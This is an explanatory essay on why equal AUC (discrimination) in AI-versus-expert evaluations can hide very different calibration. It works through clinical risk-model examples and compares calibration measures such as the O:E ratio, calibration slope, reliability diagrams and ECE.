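# How Equal Discrimination Can Hide Unequal Calibration in AI Evaluations

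## Ranking cases well and stating probabilities well

Discrimination is how well an assessor, human or machine, ranks positive cases above negative ones. Calibration is how closely the assessor's stated probabilities match the outcomes. If the assessor is well calibrated, about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability turn out positive. Researchers who compare an AI system with human experts often report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures discrimination alone. A system can therefore match the experts' AUC while its probabilities are far too high or too low.

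### A risk figure and the decision that hangs on it

British family doctors use calculators that estimate a patient's chance of developing heart disease or a stroke within ten years from age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other details. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, checked two of them against the records of two million patients. One was QRISK2, built on British data. The other was the older American Framingham equation, in a version adjusted by NICE, which issues British clinical guidance.

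Suppose such a calculator gives a man 12%. His own future cannot settle whether the figure was right, since he either falls ill or does not. It takes a large group: if about 12 of every 100 men who receive 12% fall ill, the calculator is calibrated at that level. Discrimination concerns whether the men who fell ill had higher figures than the men who stayed well, and the two properties can come apart completely. A calculator that gave 6% to every man who later fell ill and 4% to everyone else would discriminate perfectly, and its 6% would be absurd. One that gave every man 8.66%, the ten-year risk that Collins and Altman observed among men aged 30 to 84, would be right on average and could not tell any man from any other. That 8.66% is the base rate, the share of positive cases in a population. (Medical papers call it prevalence when the disease is already present.)

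A probability usually feeds a decision, and the decision needs an operating threshold: the score above which somebody acts. For the heart calculators the traditional threshold was 20%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain what such a number commits a doctor to, using women with an ovarian tumour who are about to have surgery. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so a surgeon who follows the rule accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range between 5%, which accepts nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one, and 40%, which accepts three for every two. All of this arithmetic assumes that 10% means 10%. If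 the women who receive 10% in fact have cancer 2% of the time, the surgeon is accepting a trade that nobody chose. (Some medical papers use "calibration" for the choice of the threshold itself. That is a different job, and "threshold setting" is a clearer name for it.)

Once the threshold is set, three proportions describe the results. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the assessor flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the assessor does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

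### Building the ROC curve

An assessor scores nine patients, four of them sick and five healthy. The sick patients get 90%, 70%, 60% and 30%, and the healthy ones get 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. We then lower a threshold from the top, one score at a time, and flag everyone at or above it.

| Threshold | Flags among 4 sick | Flags among 5 healthy | Sensitivity | 1 − specificity | Positive predictive value |
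|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 3 | 2 | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 5% | 4 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the assessor flags nobody, to the top right, where the assessor flags everybody. As the threshold falls, each sick patient flagged moves the curve up by a quarter, and each healthy patient flagged moves it right by a fifth. At 60%, the assessor flags a sick and a healthy patient together, so the curve moves diagonally. The area under the curve would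 be 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for scores unrelated to the disease, whose curve would follow the diagonal from corner to corner.

The area under this curve is 0.875, and there is a way to get the number without drawing anything. Four sick and five healthy patients make twenty pairs. The sick patients at 90% and 70% outrank all five healthy ones, which gives ten wins. The one at 60% outranks four and ties with one, for four and a half. The one at 30% outranks three. That makes 17.5 out of 20, or 0.875 again. In general,

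AUC = P(positive scores higher than negative) + ½ P(the two scores tie),

where the positive and the negative case are each drawn at random. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out this equivalence for radiologists and stressed that it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Only the order of the scores enters the count, so the AUC would be the same if the 90% had been 61%.

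### Why the AUC became the headline figure

The percentage of correct decisions is a very poor measure of a test when a disease is rare. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, gives the standard example: if 1% of the people in a screening programme have the disease, a system that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Reporting sensitivity and specificity instead avoids this problem, but a single pair of them depends both on how well the test separates the sick from the healthy and on how readily its user calls a case positive. If test A has higher sensitivity and test B has higher specificity, we can't tell from those pairs alone which test is better. We usually can from their full ROC curves, and the area under each curve summarizes it as one number.

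Machine learning researchers adopted the measure for the same reasons. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, tested six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended the AUC over accuracy as a single-number measure. The AUC later became popular mostly because of two advantages Bradley listed, that it needs no choice of threshold and that it does not change with the base rate.

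The claim about the base rate holds only if the distribution of scores among positives and the distribution among negatives each stay the same. Replacing each healthy patient in the table above with ten copies meets this condition and raises the number of healthy patients from five to fifty. Sensitivity and the false positive rate don't change in any row, and neither does the AUC. But the 60% threshold now flags ten healthy people along with the three sick ones, so the positive predictive value drops from 75% to 23%.

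Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on ROC analysis when class proportions change if the features cause the class, or if a class contains subgroups that grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted the warning for cases where the features cause the class. They used Webb and Ting's example of a golfer who plays only on pleasant days without other commitments. If the golfer starts playing more often, the weather or the golfer's commitments must have changed, and the days without golf will look different too. In an epidemic, by contrast, infection causes the symptoms. More people are infected, but each infected person coughs and runs a fever much as before, so the ROC curve should stay much the same.

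They also conceded the point about subgroups, which matters a good deal in medicine. Metz notes that the height of an ROC curve depends on the mix of early and advanced disease among patients who have it. A cancer centre sees more cancer than a screening clinic, and probably more advanced cancer, so when base rates differ between two real hospitals, the AUC will often differ too.

Some researchers go further and call the AUC misleading whenever positives are rare. Van Calster and colleagues reject this, and their argument is stronger. The AUC measures ranking as well at a base rate of 1% as at 50%. The mistake is using it to judge predictive value or the harm done by errors, which it doesn't measure.

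Evaluations often report the AUC alone. *Artificial intelligence for venous thromboembolism risk stratification in surgical patients* reviewed 34 studies of AI models that predict blood clots in surgical patients. All of them gave an AUC, but only 12 reported calibration. Work on language models sometimes leaves calibration out on purpose. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two signals of whether a model's answer is correct, the confidence that the model reports and the agreement among repeated answers. It uses the AUC because both signals may rank answers properly even if their values are not accurate probabilities. The AUC is a sensible way to compare how well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show whether a user who reads "90% sure" should expect nine right answers in ten.

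### Putting human experts on the same chart

An AI system gives each case a score, so we can draw its ROC curve by varying the threshold. A radiologist who only decides "biopsy" or "no biopsy" has one sensitivity and one specificity, which is a single point on the chart. If the system's curve passes above that point, the system can find more cancers than the radiologist at the same false alarm rate.

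Metz imagines two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms for breast cancer. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality, and the other waits for stronger evidence. The first finds more cancers but causes more needless biopsies, so their points lie far apart on the same ROC curve.

Drawing an ROC curve for a human reader requires graded answers. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal, on five grades from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Each grade serves as a threshold. Flagging only the scans rated "definitely abnormal" gives a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 3%. Adding "probably abnormal" gives 86% and 22%, adding "questionable" gives 90% and 33%, and adding "probably normal" gives 94% and 43%. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area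 under the curve of 0.893.

Such a chart can be misleading when comparing people with machines. Five grades produce many ties, and straight lines between a few points cut off some of the area under the true curve; a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings encloses an area of 0.911. A machine with finely graded scores loses almost no area this way, so the comparison slightly favours it.

Averaging radiologists' results is more misleading. Suppose one radiologist worked at this reader's strictest threshold and another, equally skilled, at the most lenient of the four. Their average would be a sensitivity of 79% at a false positive rate of 23%, but the curve they share reaches 86% at 22%. A machine with exactly their skill would appear to beat "the average radiologist" only because the two humans chose different thresholds.

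The last problem is that ratings like "probably abnormal" are not numerical probabilities, so nobody can check whether they came true as often as they should have. A reader study of this kind can yield a valid AUC for the experts but no information about their calibration.

### One AUC, two courses of action

Equal AUCs do not guarantee equally good ranking at the false positive rates that doctors would tolerate. Metz points out that two ROC curves can cross and still enclose the same area, with one of them higher in that range. Even identical curves can come from different probabilities. If a second assessor gives each of the nine patients exactly half the first assessor's figure, the order is the same, so the AUC is again 0.875. But if the rule is to treat at 50% or above, four patients are treated using the first assessor's figures and none using the second's.

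The heart calculators come close to this in real data. For men aged 35 to 74, Collins and Altman found an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for the NICE version of Framingham, a modest gap. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overstated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at nearly every age. At the 20% threshold QRISK2 flagged 110 men in every 1,000 and Framingham flagged 206. The 96 extra men included only 9 who went on to have a cardiovascular event. When Collins and Altman lowered the QRISK2 threshold to 15%, it flagged 191 men and caught 27 events, against 206 men and the same 27 events for Framingham at 20%. Most of the disagreement, then, was about what "20%" meant, and had little to do with which men were at greater risk. (The opinion article *Calibration* (2019) retells this case with an AUC of 0.776 for Framingham, which would put it ahead of QRISK2. That is the women's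 figure.)

A wrong probability can do harm even when no decision threshold is applied. *Calibration* gives the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. However well the model ranks couples, a probability that is much too high gives false hope to people deciding whether to have the treatment.

AI systems raise the same difficulty once they are in use. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) notes that the AUC covers all thresholds, whereas a system in use works at one, and that its users may read its confidence values as probabilities. If a hospital applied one probability threshold to both an AI system and a panel of radiologists with the same AUC, the system might send twice as many women for biopsy as the panel, or half as many.

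## Why the AUC cannot see the size of a probability

The AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores, meaning one that always keeps the higher of two scores higher. Examples include halving every probability, squaring it, or replacing it with its rank.

The proof covers one pair of cases at a time, a positive case with score s and a negative case with score t. Let h be the change applied to the scores.

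- If s > t, then h(s) > h(t), so a win stays a win.
- If s = t, then h(s) = h(t), so a tie stays a tie.
- If s < t, then h(s) < h(t), so a loss stays a loss.

A strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the counts of wins and ties the same, so the AUC stays the same. *proxymate* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and adds that "strictly" matters. A change that never reverses the order may still turn two different scores into a tie, and then the AUC can change.

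### Two assessors with the same AUC

Suppose 1,000 cases include 100 positives and fall into three risk bands. Assessors A and B both sort the cases into these bands correctly, but they assign the bands different probabilities.

| Band | Cases | Positives | Negatives | True rate | A states | B states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 14 | 686 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Middle | 200 | 36 | 164 | 18% | 18% | 50% |
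| High | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The 100 positive and 900 negative cases form 90,000 pairs. A pair is a win if the positive case ranks higher, and a tie counts as half a win. The 50 positives in the high band each outrank the 850 negatives in the lower bands and tie with the 50 negatives in the same band, which gives 42,500 wins and 2,500 ties. The 36 positives in the middle band have 24,696 wins and 5,904 ties, and the 14 in the low band have no wins and 9,604 ties. Together these make 67,196 wins and 18,008 ties, so the AUC is (67,196 + 9,004)/90,000, or about 0.847.

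This count does not use the stated probabilities, so the result is the same for both assessors. But A is perfectly calibrated, while B overstates the risk by 18, 32 and 40 percentage points in the three bands. B's average prediction is 33%, compared with a base rate of 10%. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat 300 people using A's figures and 1,000 using B's.

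Ties affect the AUC as *proxymate* warns. Merging A's middle and high bands and giving all 300 cases 29% would lower the AUC to 73,000/90,000, or 0.811, although the 29% would be as well calibrated as the probabilities it replaced.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a case close to that of A and B. It tested five models for chronic kidney disease on 61 people, and all five had an AUC of 1.00. Two of them classified everyone correctly. The logistic regression model found every sick person but also flagged 14 of the 23 healthy people, a specificity of only 39%. Because its ranking was perfect, a higher threshold would have removed all 14 errors. The test set was tiny and very easy, so the study illustrates the problem clearly but is poor evidence of how often it occurs.

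The AUC ignores both the level of the scores and the size of the gap between them. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a guest post on the statistician Frank Harrell's blog, notes that a pair of risks of 19% and 17% counts as much as a pair of 90% and 20%. A patient told that a model with an AUC of 0.9 predicts cancer learns something about how their risk ranks against other patients', but not how large it is.

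This also means that the AUC gives a forecaster no reason to report honest probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the AUC is not strictly proper, because honest probabilities achieve the best expected score but other probabilities always achieve it too. B could have known the true rates and exaggerated them without lowering its AUC.

### Picking the positive case from a pair

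In what psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice, an assessor sees one positive and one negative case and must pick the positive one. An assessor who picks the case with the higher score, and guesses when the scores are equal, is right whenever the positive case has the higher score and in half of the ties. The AUC is the share of pairs answered correctly this way, so A and B would both pick correctly 84.7% of the time.

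Hanley and McNeil credit this result to Green and Swets, and note that a later recognition memory experiment confirmed it with people. They describe graded readings, like those of their CT scans, as a way to get the same number with less work. The analyst pairs up the images afterwards and works out which image in each pair the reader would have chosen.

So a forced-choice test of a language model against a human expert has the same limits as an AUC. The model may choose correctly as often as the expert, but we still wouldn't know what probability either would assign to a single case. The test also doesn't reflect the base rate, because every pair contains exactly one positive, however rare positives are in the world.

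Asking for confidence in each choice may not reveal that the underlying probabilities are too high. When exactly one case in a pair is positive, the odds that it is the first one equal the first case's odds of being positive divided by the second's. Suppose an assessor overstates the odds of every case tenfold, perhaps because they have badly misjudged how common the disease is. The factor of ten cancels in the division, so the assessor's confidence in every pair is exactly right.

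### What the AUC averages over

People often say that the AUC summarizes performance "across all thresholds". Hand (2009) showed in *Measuring classifier performance* that, if thresholds are chosen to minimize expected loss, the weight each threshold gets in this summary depends on the distribution of the classifier's own scores. The AUC can therefore weight thresholds differently for different classifiers.

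Let a false alarm cost c and a missed positive cost 1 − c, so that the two costs add up to 1. It then pays to flag a case when its true chance of being positive is above c. (The 10% rule for ovarian surgery corresponds to c = 10%, with a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.) An evaluator who doesn't know c can average the loss over many values of it, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand proved that the AUC amounts to such an average:

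average loss per case = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − AUC).

The formula holds only when the weight on each value of c is the share of cases to which the model assigns that true risk.

For example, Assessor A gives 70% of cases a probability of 2%, 20% a probability of 18% and 10% a probability of 50%, so the weights on c = 2%, 18% and 50% are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the best threshold for each value of c, the loss per 1,000 cases is 18, 50 and 50. The weighted average is 0.7 × 18 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 27.6, which matches the formula's result of 1,000 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1533 = 27.6.

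Assessor C sorts the same 1,000 cases into only two bands, 824 cases with 20 positives and 176 with 80. C's AUC is also 76,200/90,000, and the average loss is again 27.6. But C's weights are 82% on c = 2.4% and 18% on c = 45%. If c really is 18%, so that a miss is about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, A's loss is 50 per 1,000 and C's is 34. They have the same AUC because it averages A's losses over one set of values of c and C's over another, even though how bad a missed cancer is shouldn't depend on which software missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

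Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. By default, these favour moderate values of c over extreme ones. Using the same weights solves the problem Hand raised, but H still does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the ROC curve, the base rate and the weights. A and B therefore get the same H.

Hand's derivation assumes that the user sets each threshold by the true risk behind a score. With B, the user would have to know that "50%" stands for 18%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the AUC as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the model. The version that people get may perform much worse. If c is 18% and the user takes B's figures at face value, all 1,000 cases are above the threshold, and the 900 false alarms produce a loss of 162. Ignoring B and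 flagging nobody would produce a loss of 82.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, objected that Hand's conclusion depends on users always finding the best threshold, which real users often don't. They imagine a user who picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. The expected loss still falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the costs now have the same weights for every model. But many thresholds chosen this way are poor, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 when the costs and the base rate are balanced on average.

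Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) agreed that the AUC is coherent on this reading but thought the reading unrealistic, because it treats a plan to flag almost nobody and a plan to flag almost everybody as equally likely. They also showed that the original objection doesn't depend on costs. It still applies when one averages the share of correct decisions, since the AUC then draws its probability thresholds from a different distribution for each model.

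I think Hand is right about comparisons of decisions, and both sides accept the AUC as a measure of ranking. But neither account helps a person who takes a stated "20%" to mean 20%. Hand assumes a user who translates every score into a true risk, and Flach and colleagues assume one who treats the scores as a ranking.

### When ranking is enough

The best argument for the AUC is that ranking is harder to get right than calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 machine learning methods on 30 data sets and concludes that discrimination has to come from training, while calibration can be repaired afterwards. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of 150 trials. Recalibration cut the average test statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, below the failure threshold of 1.96, and lowered the AUC by only 0.6%.

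There is no such repair for a poor ranking. The imaginary heart calculator that gave every man 8.66% has an AUC of 0.5, and no increasing change to its one score will tell the men apart. (Manokhin states the invariance rule for any change that never reverses the order, which is slightly too strong, because of ties.)

Two details weaken the argument a little. As Manokhin acknowledges, the test mostly checks whether the average prediction matches the base rate, so a model can pass it and still be wrong at particular levels of risk. The repair also made CatBoost, a similar method that was better calibrated to begin with, 2.1% worse on log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

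The argument justifies choosing between models by AUC when somebody will recalibrate the chosen model before anyone uses it, but not calling a system as good as an expert when its users will see the raw probabilities.

Some tasks need only a ranking. If a fraud team can investigate 100 of 1,000 transactions, A and B rank the same 100 highest, and 50 of those are fraudulent. Hand and Anagnostopoulos give medical screening and fraud detection with limited resources as cases where a threshold may reasonably differ between models. But they say that once the capacity is known, a direct count is better than the AUC. If the team can investigate 176 transactions, there are 80 frauds among the 176 that C ranks highest and about 64 among those that A ranks highest, even though C and A have equal AUCs.

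Lending is a less clear case. According to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), lenders and regulators care most about ranking customers by risk, because the ranking decides each customer's rating class, which drives interest rates and fees. But lenders still need another way to find out how often each class defaults. The paper also reports four other measures alongside the AUC.

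*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows how a model's loss depends on the way its threshold is set. It compares a naive Bayes model (AUC 0.79) with a decision tree (AUC 0.67) under three ways of setting the threshold, and averages the loss over all cost ratios.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
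| At the stated probability that the costs call for | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By flagging a share of cases that matches the relative cost of a miss | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree has a much lower AUC than naive Bayes, but it has a lower loss whenever the user relies on the stated probabilities. Naive Bayes does better when the user ignores them and works from the ranking, which gives the lowest loss of the six combinations. A user who knows to do this should prefer the better ranker. The middle row applies to a doctor with a 10% rule for surgery or a couple deciding on fertility treatment.

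### When the threshold has to come from somewhere else

Fixing the scale later also assumes that suitable data will be available. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested what happens when they aren't. The study used eleven automatic metrics, all from 2022 or earlier, that score whether a generated text is faithful to its source. Its nine data sets came from a benchmark that recommended ranking such metrics by AUC.

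For each data set, Opitz fitted a logistic curve to each metric's scores on the other eight, counted a text as faithful if the curve gave it more than 50%, and measured the accuracy. Opitz calls this step calibration, but it only set a threshold, since accuracy depended only on which side of 50% a text fell. The average AUC was 73.9 out of 100, and the average accuracy was 64.0%. Q2, a metric based on question answering, ranked third by AUC and first by accuracy. ANLI, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, fell from first to second.

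The difference between 73.9 and 64.0 is weak evidence because the two measures are on different scales. Changes in the metrics' ranking are better evidence, but one of the largest is misleading. On a set of summaries called MNBM, the old word-overlap metric BLEU ranked second of eleven by accuracy, at 89.8%, but last by AUC, at 49.3, which is no better than guessing. Three other metrics also had an accuracy of exactly 89.8%, so all four had almost certainly given nearly every summary the same label, which was the most common one. BLEU's accuracy therefore overstated its ability to judge the summaries, and its AUC was the better measure.

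With thresholds learned on other data, three metrics had an accuracy of about 18% on another set of summaries, much worse than a coin flip, though their AUCs were between 60 and 76. They had probably labelled nearly everything the other way. When Opitz instead set the thresholds on 80% of a data set and tested on the remaining 20%, average accuracy rose to between 72% and 74%, and the ranking of the metrics by accuracy moved closer to their ranking by AUC, though Q2 still led.

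Newer detectors show the same gap in their probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model. The SC detector ranked second by AUC, but when it gave a text a 5% to 20% chance of containing a hallucination, the real rate was between 39% and 69%. After a correction to its scores, the SemE detector was the best calibrated but ranked only fourth by AUC.

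## Measures of calibration and how each can mislead

Assessors A and B rank the same 1,000 cases identically, but A's probabilities are right and B's are far too high. Any sensible measure of calibration tells them apart. Measures disagree on harder comparisons because "the probabilities match the outcomes" can mean several things. *Calibration* distinguishes four levels. At the mean level, the average prediction equals the base rate. At the weak level, the predictions also have the right spread, neither too close to 0% and 100% nor too close to the base rate. At the moderate level, which is calibration in the usual sense, every stated probability matches the observed frequency. At the strong level, this match holds for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice.

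### The average prediction

The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the number of positive cases with the number that the probabilities imply:

O:E ratio = observed positives / sum of the stated probabilities.

The ratio is the number of positive cases divided by the sum of the probabilities. A's probabilities add up to 100 and 100 cases are positive, so its ratio is 1. B's add up to 330, so its ratio is 0.30. A ratio below 1 means the probabilities are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. Van Calster and colleagues computed it for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women about to have surgery. Of their tumours, 434 were malignant, but the probabilities added up to only about 353, so the ratio was 1.23. ADNEX's AUC on the same women was 0.91.

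Errors in opposite directions cancel in this ratio. Suppose an assessor reversed the three risk bands, giving 13% to the low band, 4% to the middle one and 1% to the high one. The probabilities would add up to 91 + 8 + 1 = 100, giving a perfect ratio despite an AUC of 0.15. A good ratio also means little when the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, because the average prediction will then match the event rate almost automatically.

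### The intercept and the slope

Two further numbers come from a regression on the log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The analyst fits two equations to the outcomes:

logit(true rate) = intercept + logit(stated probability)

logit(true rate) = constant + slope × logit(stated probability)

The first equation can only shift all the log odds up or down by the same amount, and the calibration intercept is the shift that fits best. It is 0 for A and −2.02 for B, which divides B's odds by about 7.6. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplied the odds by about 2.2.

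The second equation can also stretch or squeeze the predictions. A slope of 0.5 with a constant of 0 means that people who receive 90% have a true risk of 75%, and people who receive 10% have a true risk of 25%. The predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid. (A supplementary table in Van Calster and colleagues' preprint has these the wrong way round. Their own simulation settles it, since doubling the log odds of a correct model gave a slope of 0.50.)

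*Calibration* describes a model for obstructed coronary arteries that shows why both the calibration intercept and slope are useful. Of the patients used to develop the model, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck, where other researchers tested it. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04, although from the base rates alone one would expect it to underestimate risk. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. Its AUC was 0.69.

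The slope for B is 1.01, which is almost perfect but misleading. If an analyst corrects B's figures with the fitted equation, the three bands get about 3%, 12% and 55%, with an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1. But the true rates are 2%, 18% and 50%, so a doctor who uses the corrected figures and treats patients at a risk of 15% or more would leave the whole middle band untreated. B makes the step from the low band to the middle one too small and the step from the middle band to the high one too large, and a single slope averages the two errors.

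### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, puts the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. A calibrated assessor's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overestimation, and points above it mean underestimation.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made these diagrams standard in machine learning by comparing two networks that sort images into 100 classes. The confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues also point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a handful. A histogram of the predictions below the diagram shows these counts.

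Most models rarely give two cases exactly the same probability, so the analyst has to group nearby predictions into bins and plot one point for each. The choice of bins can greatly change the resulting diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three very different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 25%, produced by a bin that held few forecasts.

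An alternative called CORP uses the data to set the bins. It assumes only that a higher forecast never goes with a lower true rate. Suppose six days had forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and it rained on the second, fifth and sixth. Each day starts as its own bin, with a rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a bin has a higher rate than the next one, the algorithm merges them. The second day's rate of 1 is higher than the third day's 0, so those days merge into a bin with a rate of 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth day's 0, so all three days merge into a bin with a rate of 1/3. The final rates are 0 for the first day, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two. Analysts don't choose the bins, so any two with the same data will draw the same curve.

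The method merged all of the European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey between 17% and 38% into one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time. It merged those between 40% and 81% into another, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

With 86 forecasts, some of this is luck, so Dimitriadis and colleagues add one of two kinds of band to the curve. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows where the true rates plausibly lie. Both assume independent cases, which is doubtful for consecutive days of weather. The curve's error also shrinks slowly as cases are added. Halving it takes about eight times as many cases when forecasts can take any value, compared with four times when there are only a few distinct forecasts.

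### Turning the diagram into a number

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average stated probability in bin − share of positives in bin|.

B's gaps are 18, 32 and 40 points, so B's ECE is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.23. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.40. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result. This gives large gaps more weight, and for B it comes to 0.24. The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces the bins with a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes and averages the distance between each person's stated probability and the curve.

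Another forecaster knows that the base rate is 10% and gives every case a probability of 10%. All 1,000 cases fall into one bin, 10% of them are positive, and the ECE is 0.

| | A | B | B after the intercept and slope correction | 10% for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.5 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −2.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.01 | 1 | undefined |
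| ECE | 0 | 0.23 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0 | 0.24 | 0.034 | 0 |

The constant forecaster matches A on every calibration measure except the slope, which cannot be computed because the predictions are all the same. Like the imaginary heart calculator that gave every man 8.66%, it is no use for deciding whom to treat.

A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate gets the best possible ECE without giving the correct probabilities, so the ECE is not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues class it that way. In a finite sample, this forecaster can score better than the true probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people, with a base rate of 30.4%, and the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033. A forecaster who gave everyone 30.4%, with everyone in one bin, would average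 about 0.012.

The ECE is never smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the base rate, and it equals that gap when all the errors go in one direction. B's average prediction is 33% against a base rate of 10%, a gap of 0.23. ADNEX's average prediction was about 39.5%, while 48.5% of the tumours were malignant, a gap of 0.09, and its ECE was 0.091. For both, the ECE adds almost no information beyond this gap.

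### Why the ECE comes out too low or too high

Binning can hide errors. B's corrected figures are too high in the low band, too low in the middle band and too high in the high band. With ten equal bins, the three bands fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.026. With two bins, split at 50%, the low and middle bands share a bin and their errors partly cancel, so the ECE falls to 0.010, and with one bin it is 0.

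Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can understate a model's true calibration error but never overstate it. They also proved that for any set of bins, there are cases where a model looks perfectly calibrated but has a true error of at least 0.49. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 images, the root-mean-square error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice as high with finer bins. Some of that rise may be noise, because finer bins hold fewer images. With 100 bins of 250 images, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an error of roughly 0.02 unless the analyst corrected for the noise.

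The noise comes from having few cases in a bin. Suppose ten cases receive a forecast of 50%, and 50% is correct. Exactly five will be positive only about a quarter of the time, and the observed share of positives will differ from 50% by 12.3 points on average. Because the ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, these chance gaps don't cancel out across bins. The expected gap in a bin of n correctly forecast cases is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For forecasts of 50%, that is 4 points with 100 cases and 1.3 points with 1,000.

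This is why the simulated true probabilities had an ECE of 0.033, about what chance alone would produce with ten groups of 100 people. Their ICI was 0.021, so smoothing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The bias can put an estimate outside its own confidence interval. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its ECE was 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.050. They had computed the interval by resampling the same 894 women, and each resample adds random variation to that already in the data.

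For the root-mean-square version there is a good correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology. In each bin, the analyst subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would be expected to produce:

corrected squared gap = (stated − observed)² − observed × (1 − observed) / (cases in bin − 1).

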